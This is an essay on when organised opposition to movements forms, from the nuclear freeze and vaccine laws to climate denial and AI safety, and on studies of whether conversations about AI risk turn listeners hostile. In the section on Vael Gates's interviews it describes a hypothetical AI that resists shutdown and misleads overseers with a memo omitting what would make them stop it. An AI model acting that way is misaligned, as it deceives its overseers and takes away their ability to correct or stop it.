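The nuclear freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The American researcher Randall Forsberg drafted its founding statement in 1980, and volunteers spread the idea through churches, living rooms and town meetings. Few movements have relied more on conversations between neighbours, so if such conversations provoke organised opposition, the campaign should have provoked some.

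In November 1980, voters in 59 of 62 western Massachusetts towns backed a nuclear weapons freeze. In March 1982, about 160 Vermont town meetings endorsed it. These places had unusually many advocates, but no large local opposition seems to have formed.

The serious opposition to the nuclear freeze campaign came from Washington, and it intensified as the campaign began to win. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982. That August a freeze resolution failed in the House of Representatives by two votes, and in November voters approved one in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot. President Reagan's officials spent much of the year speaking against the freeze, and Reagan said that foreign agents had helped instigate the movement, though the FBI reported in 1983 that the Soviet Union did not control it. The House passed a version of the resolution in May 1983, by 278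 votes to 149.

Most of the private groups that joined the opposition were older than the nuclear freeze campaign. The Committee on the Present Danger dated from 1976, and more than thirty of its members took jobs in the Reagan administration. The American Security Council, which had defence contractors among its supporters, set up the Coalition for Peace Through Strength in 1978. Both groups had been fighting an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union. The preacher Jerry Falwell founded the Moral Majority in 1979 and turned it against the freeze in 1983.

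All three of Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions held: the campaign was winning votes, it threatened new weapons programmes, and its opponents had an ally in the president. The opponents also needed little new money, because officials could argue against the freeze as part of their jobs. These opponents would probably have rejected any limit on American weapons, even if a neighbour had politely made the case to them.

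### School vaccine laws

California offers a rough comparison between requiring a conversation and requiring a vaccine. Under a law that took effect in January 2014, parents who wanted their child to skip vaccines because of their beliefs first had to hear about the risks and benefits from a health professional. In June 2015, after a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland, Governor Jerry Brown signed a law that abolished belief exemptions. Far more people opposed this second law than had campaigned against the first.

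Hundreds of parents came to the state capitol to testify against the 2015 bill. New groups such as A Voice for Choice joined older ones such as the National Vaccine Information Center, which parents had founded in 1982. Opponents tried to force a referendum but fell well short of the roughly 366,000 signatures they needed. A Texas legislator also proposed ending exemptions, and angry mothers formed Texans for Vaccine Choice, which later campaigned against him in a primary. He lost his seat in 2018.

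The contrast between the two Californian laws suggests that compulsion provoked more organising than the doctors' conversations did. The comparison is not conclusive, because by 2015 the measles outbreak had put vaccines in the news and parents could already find each other on Facebook. David Broniatowski and colleagues later studied 204 Facebook pages that opposed vaccines. Activity on the pages that presented refusal as a civil liberty jumped in January 2015, and over the decade civil liberties took up more of the discussion and vaccine safety less. Meyer and Staggenborg would expect this shift, since an argument about freedom can hold a coalition together for longer than an argument about one ingredient.

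Their condition about allies fits this case less well. The opponents organised even though they had few powerful allies in the state, where Democrats controlled the legislature and the medical associations supported the bill. Their most powerful ally, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, spoke at their rallies in 2015 but did not become federal health secretary until 2025.

A few people provided much of the money for groups opposed to vaccines. *The Washington Post* reported in 2019 that a New York couple, Bernard and Lisa Selz, had given more than $3 million to such groups. They supplied about three quarters of the Informed Consent Action Network's income in 2017. The newspaper also found that Joseph Mercola, who sells food supplements, had provided about 40 per cent of the National Vaccine Information Center's funding.

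Private conversations more plausibly played a role in opposition to vaccines than in the freeze. Parents who campaign against vaccines often say they began after a doctor dismissed their belief that a vaccine had harmed their child. These accounts may be sincere but mistaken about what led the parents to campaign, though they describe a private conversation that went badly. Many of these parents already believed in the injury before the conversation, and that belief was probably the stronger motive.

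### Who paid to oppose climate policy

Some AI safety advocates look to the history of climate change for lessons on how to persuade people. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, notes that half the American public became substantially more sceptical of climate change as the evidence converged. It suggests that presenting detailed arguments forcefully is not the way to win people over, and that the AI safety community could provoke the same polarisation. The advice may be good, but it does not account for the organisations that were working to produce the scepticism.

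Many of the opponents had worked on other issues for decades. Brulle and Aronczyk trace the opposition to three sources. The first was Wise Use, a western American revolt against limits on the use of public land, which grew from about 200 member groups in 1988 to more than 1,500 in 1995. The second was the network of free-market think tanks and foundations that had expanded since the 1950s. The third was the public relations industry. E. Bruce Harrison, who had helped the chemical industry respond to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, opened a firm specialising in environmental issues in 1973. By 1992 it claimed to represent more than eighty of the 500 largest American companies.

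These groups took up climate change when governments did. In 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that warming had begun, and the United Nations set up its climate panel. In 1989, companies and trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose action, and the Marshall Institute published its first report on warming. Scholars disagree on when the countermovement began. *Foundations of climate change denial* dates it from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, while *Climate policy conflict in the U.S. states* traces it to the reaction against the environmental laws of the 1960s and 1970s. Each date follows a success for environmentalists, which supports the theory, but they had so many successes that almost any starting date would follow one.

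*Climate policy conflict in the U.S. states* also describes how the opponents learned from a backlash against themselves. When the Reagan administration attacked environmental rules directly, environmentalists mobilised, and opponents concluded that it was safer to undermine the science behind the rules. According to a study that Brulle and Aronczyk cite, conservative think tanks were involved in 92 per cent of the books sceptical of climate change published between 1972 and 2005. A reader who became more sceptical in those years may never have met a climate advocate.

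The funding is better documented than in the other cases, though the record is still incomplete. Drexel University's *Not Just the Koch Brothers* reports that the sociologist Robert Brulle traced 5,299 grants, worth $558 million, from 140 foundations to 91 organisations between 2003 and 2010. The organisations' combined income was just over $900 million a year, and the traced grants made up about 8 per cent of it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Meet the Money Behind the Climate Denial Movement* quotes Brulle cautioning that most of these organisations work on several issues and did not spend all of this income on climate.

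A later study, *Obstructing action* (Brulle, Hall and colleagues, 2021), found that the organisations' annual funding rose from $357 million in 2003 to $808 million in 2018, or about 3.4 per cent a year after inflation. According to a summary by CSSN, a network of researchers who study opposition to climate policy, 74 per cent of the contributions came from sources that the study could not identify. We can't ask anonymous donors about their motives, and some may have given because an environmentalist had insulted them. But personal insults aren't needed to explain opposition from organisations that existed before the warnings and opposed many kinds of regulation.

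### A comparison of 164 countries

Case histories like these start with a countermovement and trace how it formed. A better test would also include places where none appeared. Furuta and Bromley (2025) did this for climate change in *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*. They listed 548 non-profit organisations, in 51 countries, that had worked against climate action, and asked what predicted whether a country had at least one by a given year between 1990 and 2018. Almost two thirds of the organisations were American, but leaving out the United States did not change the results.

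The strength of a country's environmental policy was a good predictor of whether it had an opposition group. Countries were more likely to have one if they had joined more environmental treaties, had an older environment ministry, had more environmental organisations or had passed more climate laws. With other factors held at their averages, a country with the strongest commitments had a 50 per cent predicted chance of having an opposition group, compared with less than 20 per cent for a country with the weakest.

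Economic interests were a much weaker predictor. Greenhouse gas emissions per person and the size of a country's industry made no reliable difference. Countries that earned more from oil were less likely to have an opposition group, possibly because governments that depend on oil revenue are unlikely to pass the laws that would provoke one. Having a right-wing national leader made no difference either. This is some evidence against the condition about allies, although a group can also find allies in a parliament or a newspaper.

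Furuta and Bromley often could not tell when an organisation had taken up climate change, so they used the year it was founded. They counted every organisation founded before 1990 as active from 1990. Because of that assumption alone, 25 countries counted as having a group in 1990. The Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *A global movement opposing climate policies is on the rise* points out that they also did not look at who funded the groups. A foreign company could therefore have paid for a group in a country with no oil.

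Furuta and Bromley did not count conversations, so their results don't rule out that conversations provoked the opposition. A country with many environmental organisations presumably also has many environmentalists talking to their neighbours. But the age of a ministry and the number of treaties also predicted opposition, and neither has much to do with how advocates behave in conversation.

### The accelerationists' own account

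AI safety advocates faced organised opposition before they had helped pass many laws. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 among a group of mostly pseudonymous users who wanted AI and other technology to develop as fast as possible. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety. The best-known accelerationist posted as "Beff Jezos". In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and founded a company that designs AI hardware.

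In their early writing, the accelerationists drew on physics to argue that life and intelligence tend to spread and use more energy, and that people should help this along. Verdon has described the movement as a response to the pessimism about technology that he and his friends saw spreading around them.

This fits the theory only loosely. No government was close to halting AI research in 2022, and the accelerationists had no powerful allies until investors such as Marc Andreessen supported them in 2023. But effective altruism was more visible in 2022 than ever before. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had not yet collapsed, had set up a foundation that planned to give away at least $100 million that year, partly for AI safety. If money and prestige count as success, the movement was succeeding, as the theory requires.

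One-on-one conversations are a more plausible origin for the accelerationists than for any earlier countermovement. The founders and the people they mocked used the same websites and often worked in the same industry, so they had plenty of chances to annoy each other. But most of the arguments we know about took place in public, where a joke at an opponent's expense wins followers. No one has surveyed the accelerationists to find out how many first heard about AI risk from someone who handled the conversation badly.

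### Industry money in politics

The better-funded opposition formed when Meyer and Staggenborg would predict. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring AI developers to guard against catastrophes, and the governor vetoed it after heavy lobbying. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a similar bill. On 1 July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI. That August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new network of political action committees that aimed to defeat candidates who favoured strict AI laws. Its first named target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the New York bill.

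By spring 2026 the network had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. A second group, Innovation Council Action, also campaigns for the industry and has ties to *All-In*, a technology podcast with links to the White House.

These donors had obvious interests at stake and allies in the administration. A bill can cost an AI company money however its advocates behave, which is enough to explain why investors wanted to stop one.

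Transformer offers nearly the opposite of the conversational explanation. It argues that AI safety advocates spoke too little to the public, preferring closed-door meetings with officials and executives, and so left a vacuum that industry lobbyists and angry populists filled. The secrecy probably made people suspicious of the advocates. But the lobbyists would surely have mobilised anyway once legislators introduced bills, since climate advocates talked to the public for decades and still faced a much larger lobby.

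### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on Twitter that he was leaving Anthropic because he feared AI companies were gambling with human survival. His posts had 173 million views within weeks. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling in which public attention to AI rose more in one week than in the previous year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to pace development of the most advanced systems, and several lawmakers called for regulation.

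A wave of attacks followed almost at once. Critics on Twitter described the people warning about AI as doomers, cultists and agents of the "woke left". A Pentagon account said that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Around the same time, President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

Tyler Johnston wanted to know whether this was a spontaneous reaction or a campaign. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a doomer cult, attacking METR (a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities), and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had circulated for a long time, but all nine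 spiked immediately after the resignation.

According to Johnston, much of the criticism started with or spread through people with links to AI companies, the industry's political campaigners or the Trump administration. Accounts linked to Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Andreessen Horowitz were among the most active. He also found heavy posting from people with no known ties to the industry, including the commentator Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger" and whose website has opposed vaccines for years. A few were on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismisses fears about AI as industry hype.

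The timing fits countermovement theory, but Johnston's method can't fully support his headline. He searched for hostile posts, so he was bound to find hostile accounts. Posts of every kind about AI safety must have increased that week, so he would need to compare the attacks with ordinary discussion to show that the attacks increased more. Ties to the industry don't prove coordination either, because people with the same interests would respond to the same news without anyone telling them to.

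Johnston also has a side in the dispute. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to be more accountable, and he had been in conflict with the industry long before September. He concedes that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. He concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets."

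### The critics' case

Critics would say that Coxon's resignation was itself part of an organised campaign. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build machines with human-level intelligence, made this argument in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He described the resignation as part of "a well orchestrated media manipulation strategy by an organized ideological group". According to Goertzel, Coxon had believed in the danger, and belonged to the group, before he worked for an AI company. Goertzel acknowledged that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt.

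Money is a large part of the complaint. Transformer reports that Andreessen has called efforts to communicate the risks "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". Coefficient Giving, a foundation that gets most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has given hundreds of millions of dollars to work on AI safety. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Even critics with no financial stake may find it odd that a company selling AI also pays for a campaign to regulate it.

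People inside the AI safety field have made similar points. Transformer quotes the independent researcher Richard Ngo, who said outsiders would find it hard to know how far to trust the field's stated motives, because acting on those motives often leads to the same results as deliberate power-seeking. Daniel Filan of METR compared the field's closeness to AI companies with a world in which people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

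Some critics go further and say that the companies invented the danger. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists three versions of this theory: that frightening claims make the product sound powerful, distract from present harms such as plagiarism, or will persuade governments to ban smaller competitors. He replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similar disaster, and that the company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. His reply counts strongly against the claim that the fear is invented, but less against the milder claim that a company can believe in a danger and still prefer the rules that suit it.

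Goertzel's theory, in which outsiders infiltrate the AI companies, is hard to reconcile with the corporate plot, in which the companies direct the outsiders. The critics are not really one movement. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies instead of two opposing sides. So an advocate who meets hostility may be hearing from an investor who dislikes regulation, or from someone who distrusts every AI company and thinks the advocate is promoting one.

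### The November 2026 elections

Both sides spent money on the congressional elections that followed. Democrats won the House and the Senate by wide margins. In a post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It also found that AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the September attacks turned voters against AI safety, though the attacks plainly did not lead to a heavy defeat for the pro-safety side.

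Transformer also wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. If Meyer and Staggenborg are right, organised opposition should now grow, because the movement it opposes is closer to winning. That opposition may also outlast public interest in the issue. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, a study of 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups in the United States, found that both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns, but the side with steadier revenue kept growing for longer. In the AI debate, companies and their investors probably have the steadier revenue, though the safety groups have rich donors.

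### Where conversations could still matter

Laws, interests and allies explain when these countermovements formed and who paid for them, but they explain less well why one engineer joins and another with the same job and shares does not. A bad conversation with an advocate could make the difference by giving the first engineer a grievance. When a campaign group later asks for volunteers, she already has a reason to think the other side is arrogant and an example to share.

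Opponents can spread stories of bad private conversations well beyond the people who were there. Groups that oppose vaccine laws, for example, publish parents' accounts of doctors who brushed them off. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to run its public engagement, then parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language. He had spoken on a podcast, but a dinner guest with a phone can make a similar private remark public too.

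Conversations may matter most with the few people who have a lot of money or a large audience. The Selzes provided most of one group's income, and *The Washington Post* could not establish how they had come to distrust vaccines. A single argument with a paediatrician might have been enough, or there may never have been one. Someone who talks about AI with a hundred ordinary acquaintances will probably never meet a donor like that, but someone who lobbies investors in San Francisco may meet several in a week. One bad evening with those investors could do more harm than all hundred conversations with acquaintances.

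People other than the advocate also have private conversations. Goertzel writes that he at first took the story of Coxon's resignation more or less at face value, but changed his mind after his son looked into the details and told him what he had found.

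## What is known about conversations on AI risk

Advocates and researchers have described several hundred conversations about AI risk, and a few experimenters have tested written warnings. Most listeners seem to have been polite, and some became more worried. But nobody set out to count the listeners who turned hostile, so we know much more about whether these conversations persuade people than about whether they create opponents.

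### Interviews with 97 researchers

The best-documented conversations are those of Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations.

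The names were chosen at random, but the people who accepted were not necessarily typical. Gates later estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the conference researchers had replied, and thought that friendly, sociable people had been more likely to do so. However, the emails offered payment and did not mention AI safety, so they would not have attracted only people who already cared about the subject.

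The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates put two arguments to each researcher and asked what they thought of them:

1. The alignment problem: highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, an instruction that engineers don't know how to turn into mathematics.
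2. Instrumental incentives: such systems will have a reason to stop people from shutting them down, because they can't reach their goals once they are off. The AI chief executive might, for example, send its overseers a one-page memo that leaves out whatever would make them stop it.

Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 said both. People were about as evenly divided on the second argument. Most of them had no fixed position to defend, unlike the participants in the experiments on deeply held convictions.

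### A follow-up that did not ask about direction

On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask for permission to share their anonymised transcripts. The other 11 did not get the email because they had already agreed to let Gates publish theirs. Gates also asked the 86 whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. They could answer each question only with yes or no.

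Gates reports in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that 82 people replied. Of these, 42 (51 per cent) said there was a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said they had taken a new action at work.

These are impressive figures for a single conversation, but neither question measured which way people's views moved. A researcher who came away convinced that AI safety was nonsense would also have answered yes to the first. The email included no question about anger, trust in Gates or hostility to the field, so even the rule of three can't put an upper limit on how many people became more hostile.

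In the published breakdowns, 45 per cent of the 47 people who had accepted the alignment argument in the interview reported a lasting effect, and the figure for the other 35 works out at 60 per cent. Gates's team took this to mean that even unconvinced people had found the discussion interesting. That is plausible, but some of them could equally have become more opposed to the argument. With groups this small, the gap could also easily be due to chance.

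Another 19 people told Gates during the interview that they had not changed their minds about anything, but seven of them reported a lasting effect months later. Becoming more certain of their existing views would produce both answers, as would starting to notice articles about AI safety.

Thirty people said at some point that AI able to do every human job would never exist, but nine of them also estimated when it would. Gates's team checked the transcripts of four of these nine and found that the estimate came later in the conversation, so those four had apparently moved towards taking the idea seriously.

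The reply rate is also mildly reassuring. People who resent a conversation often avoid the person they had it with, but only four of the 86 didn't reply, and those four may have been busy. However, an annoyed researcher might still have replied, if only to refuse permission for the transcript, which ten people did.

Some interviewees became irritated, but nobody counted how many. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated whether they had changed their minds, or people who rejected the arguments whether they would work on the problem, and this distorted the results. Of the 58 people who answered the question about changing their minds, 24 said yes, a share that Gates acknowledges is too high for this reason.

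Thirteen interviewees had expressed an interest in alignment research, but none of those who answered the follow-up reported doing anything new. The 12 people who did take new actions had all either said no to such work or given no answer. The numbers are small enough that this may be chance, though intentions were also a poor guide to action in the Dutch petition campaign.

### One advocate's recollection

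Marius Hobbhahn wrote *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* in 2022, when he was a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany. By his count, he had between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with other doctoral students, including long discussions, invited talks and short chats beside a poster. He did not survey anyone afterwards, so his account is one advocate's memory of how people reacted to him.

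One person who talked with others about AI risk found most of them more open than he had expected, but they disliked alarm. When he began with the risk of extinction, they were less likely to take him seriously, and he thinks they suspected him of wanting attention. They were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to find out what is going on inside a large model.

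This could be reactance, but Hobbhahn has a simpler explanation. People who have never heard how AI could cause extinction will find the claim implausible, just as he is sceptical when told that overuse of fertiliser will end civilisation. If he is right, the main problem was that his listeners didn't believe him, not that they felt he was trying to make up their minds for them, and explaining the risk better would help more than a gentler tone.

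Senior academics dismissed the problem more often than students did. Hobbhahn suggests several reasons: their status depended on their current field, they outranked him, and they had seen earlier excitement about AI come to nothing. He warns that he had talked with only a handful of professors, some of whom were intrigued.

Gates's interviews give little support to a general rule about seniority. Researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower h-index (a measure of how much other researchers cite someone's work) on average, and age made little difference. Perhaps professors are harder on a doctoral student than on a Stanford postdoc who is paying them for an hour-long interview.

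Hobbhahn also changed his aim. At first he tried to convince people, an approach he compares to a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses. This made most conversations feel like failures and made him less willing to consider criticism. Later he tried only to explain why some people worry about AI, and people responded better. We would expect this improvement from the persuasion penalty that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured, but by then he had also practised more and become more senior, and AI had become more impressive. He lists these explanations but can't say how much each contributed.

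Even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely did anything about it. Some preferred to redescribe their existing research to sound more like AI safety. Hobbhahn knows of people who entered the field after talking to him. He mentions nobody who began working against it, though he probably would not have heard if someone had.

A commenter who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 academics reported much the same experience, and added that conservative academics were often surprisingly receptive to arguments about extinction. The early climate experiments might lead an advocate to expect the opposite. Like the earlier accounts, though, this is a recollection from someone who already believed in the cause.

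### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, recorded the direction of change. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then interviewed him for 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The event was public rather than one-on-one, but unlike readers of a printed message, the audience could hear someone answer objections.

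The audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven probability ranges.

Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both times. Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which means only that the middle answer moved up one range from 40 to 60 per cent. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people (54) gave the same answer twice, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

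Prior familiarity with the subject made a clear difference. The counts below come from the published percentages and leave out one person who had never heard of it:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 2 |

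None of the 15 relative newcomers moved down, but in a group that small the true rate could be as high as 18 per cent. The two experts who moved down are too few to show a pattern. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have seen more merit in Kestin's objections, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values fairly well.

Moving down a range is also far from opposition. One of the six who did so could have gone from 90 per cent to 70 and still be more worried than most people. After the event, 96 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, up from 93 per cent, so only three or four people did not agree.

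People also rated their confidence in their estimates on a five-point scale. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, with 31 people becoming more confident and 7 becoming less confident. People who raised their estimates tended to gain more confidence than people who lowered them. It would be worrying if sceptics instead left more confident than before, but the survey could hardly have detected this because only six people lowered their estimates.

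Kestin and Soares had no control group, so some of the movement in both directions may come from people who ticked a neighbouring box the second time without having changed their minds. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers, and some people may have felt they ought to report more worry after hearing him.

The audience already took the risk seriously. Its median estimate before the talk was 50 per cent, while AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 had a median of 5 per cent. People who find the subject ridiculous probably did not attend a talk with that title.

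Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. Counting them, the share who lowered their estimate could be anywhere from 5 per cent (6 of 129), if none of the 40 did, to 36 per cent (46 of 129), if all of them did. The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range, because people skip surveys and leave talks early for many reasons, though anyone who walked out in disgust would be among those 40.

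### Written warnings for experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested warnings on the kind of people AI safety advocates most often argue with. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed about 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 took part.

Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings: a summary by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; an older essay by Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies; and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated."

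The survey found no obvious backlash. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance, and readers of the warnings reacted much like readers of the magazine article. However, only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. Comparing groups of that size reliably detects only differences of more than 0.8 standard deviations, twice the boomerang effect in Hart and Nisbet's climate study. The 24 people who dropped out may have been annoyed, or they may have been bored or busy.

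Some of those who stayed were annoyed. When Field asked what they found most implausible or problematic about the reading, one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another said that an argument from past trends "smells strongly of the same bullshit thinking" as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's books. A third objected that the United States was restricting AI while enemy nations were overtaking it.

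A reactance researcher would probably count all three replies as negative thoughts. But in the first two, the respondents criticize the quality of the argument and don't mention being pushed, so Hobbhahn's explanation fits better than a threat to freedom does. We can't tell how common such replies were, because the question invited complaints and Field published only a selection.

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Gates's second argument, were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation is modest (−.23) and could arise because people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it.

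### Written warnings for the public

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a small pilot study in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk and then said how it had affected them. Seventy-nine said they were more concerned and two said less. Eighty-one said they were more in favour of federal regulation and one said less. The whole task took them about three minutes.

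This is one of the few tests that let people report becoming less concerned. Two in 100 did, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent. The result is also questionable because 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, and the questions offered three ways to say that concern had risen but only one to say that it had fallen. Participants also had to judge for themselves how the text had changed their views, which people are bad at. A safer method is to ask for the same opinions before and after the reading, as *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) did with several packets of articles, including one about severe dangers to society.

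In a larger test, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared extinction with other reasons to worry about AI. It used 18 messages on six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

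Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

This ranking can't show that talk of extinction puts people off. One message has to come last even for a person who finds all 18 moving, and someone who picks a message as the least compelling may only have been indifferent to it.

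Trippenbach and colleagues propose a mechanism that could produce backlash. They cite research suggesting that people reminded of death defend their existing worldview more strongly, and argue that a slogan like the title of Soares's book will trigger this defence. Their survey did not test the idea, because it did not compare respondents' views with those of people who had read nothing.

Neither Field nor Wilson nor Trippenbach and colleagues reported how angry people were with the speaker, how much they trusted the speaker, or whether they became more willing to support the other side. Chatbots could make it cheap to run an experiment that measures these outcomes. Velez and Liu have already used a language model to argue against people's deepest convictions, so a researcher could have one discuss AI risk with thousands of people for ten minutes each, and discuss gardening with thousands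 of others for comparison. No trial of this kind seems to have been published yet. However, people might find the claim that AI may kill everyone either more convincing or more ridiculous coming from a chatbot than from a worried friend.

### Briefings of lawmakers

Campaigners have held many private meetings with legislators. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has published the most about its meetings. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. About a third sat in the House of Commons, a third in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

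One in three of the lawmakers agreed to back the group's campaign by publicly endorsing a statement that AI poses a risk of extinction and that governments should regulate the most advanced systems. People had told the campaigners at the outset that no lawmaker would sign anything so strong. A signature is stronger evidence of support than a survey answer, and because it is public, it probably also makes the signer less likely to change sides later.

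García Martínez began the briefings with the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company leaders said that AI could cause extinction. The parliamentarian could read the signatories' names, and so did not have to take a stranger's word for it.

Many people disagreed. A staff member said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop any project that was too dangerous. Others suspected technology executives of exaggerating to attract investment, or thought a state unable to keep videos of suicides off the internet had no chance of controlling AI. None of these objections was hostile, and some came from people who were, if anything, too pessimistic to act.

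The most direct report about anger comes from García Martínez, who "relentlessly" followed up with people who had not answered and reports that nobody was angry and some were grateful. But García Martínez warns in the same post that parliamentarians are usually too polite to say that a meeting was stupid or a waste of time, and so recommends judging a meeting by what people do afterwards, such as signing the statement, introducing a colleague or offering to host an event.

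That is a good test of support, but the post does not measure opposition. The two thirds of parliamentarians who did not sign could have been undecided or short of time, or they could have decided that the campaigners were cranks and told their colleagues so.

Researchers could use Hansard, the official record of debates in the British Parliament, to test whether briefings provoke backlash among legislators. García Martínez already searches it to prepare for meetings. A study could check whether members who had a briefing were more likely to later speak against regulating AI than members who had none. The comparison would be fair only if ControlAI chose at random whom to approach, because members who accept a meeting are likely to be friendlier from the start.

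In a sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez wrote that ControlAI had doubled the number of lawmakers it had briefed. The group later said that it had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year and had the support of more than 110 British lawmakers, some of whom had signed without a meeting. It also says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. All these figures come from ControlAI, which has little reason to publicize meetings that alienated lawmakers.

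### Listeners before and after September 2026

Much of this evidence is old for a fast-moving subject. Gates and Hobbhahn held their conversations before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Of Gates's interviewees, 22 per cent then thought that AI able to replace human workers in every job would never exist, most often because they couldn't see how the progress so far would lead to it. Few researchers would find that objection as easy to make now.

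Politicians have become more aware of AI's risks too. In early 2025, García Martínez found that most parliamentarians used AI only for simple tasks and knew little about its risks. By April 2026, members of a US congressional subcommittee were volunteering their own fears about AI at a roundtable, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Min's website.

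Even the Harvard event took place six months before Jacob Coxon's resignation and the attacks on AI safety that followed. Advocates will now meet fewer people who have never heard of the danger. That could make conversations easier, since Hobbhahn's listeners were put off mainly by a claim that seemed to come from nowhere.

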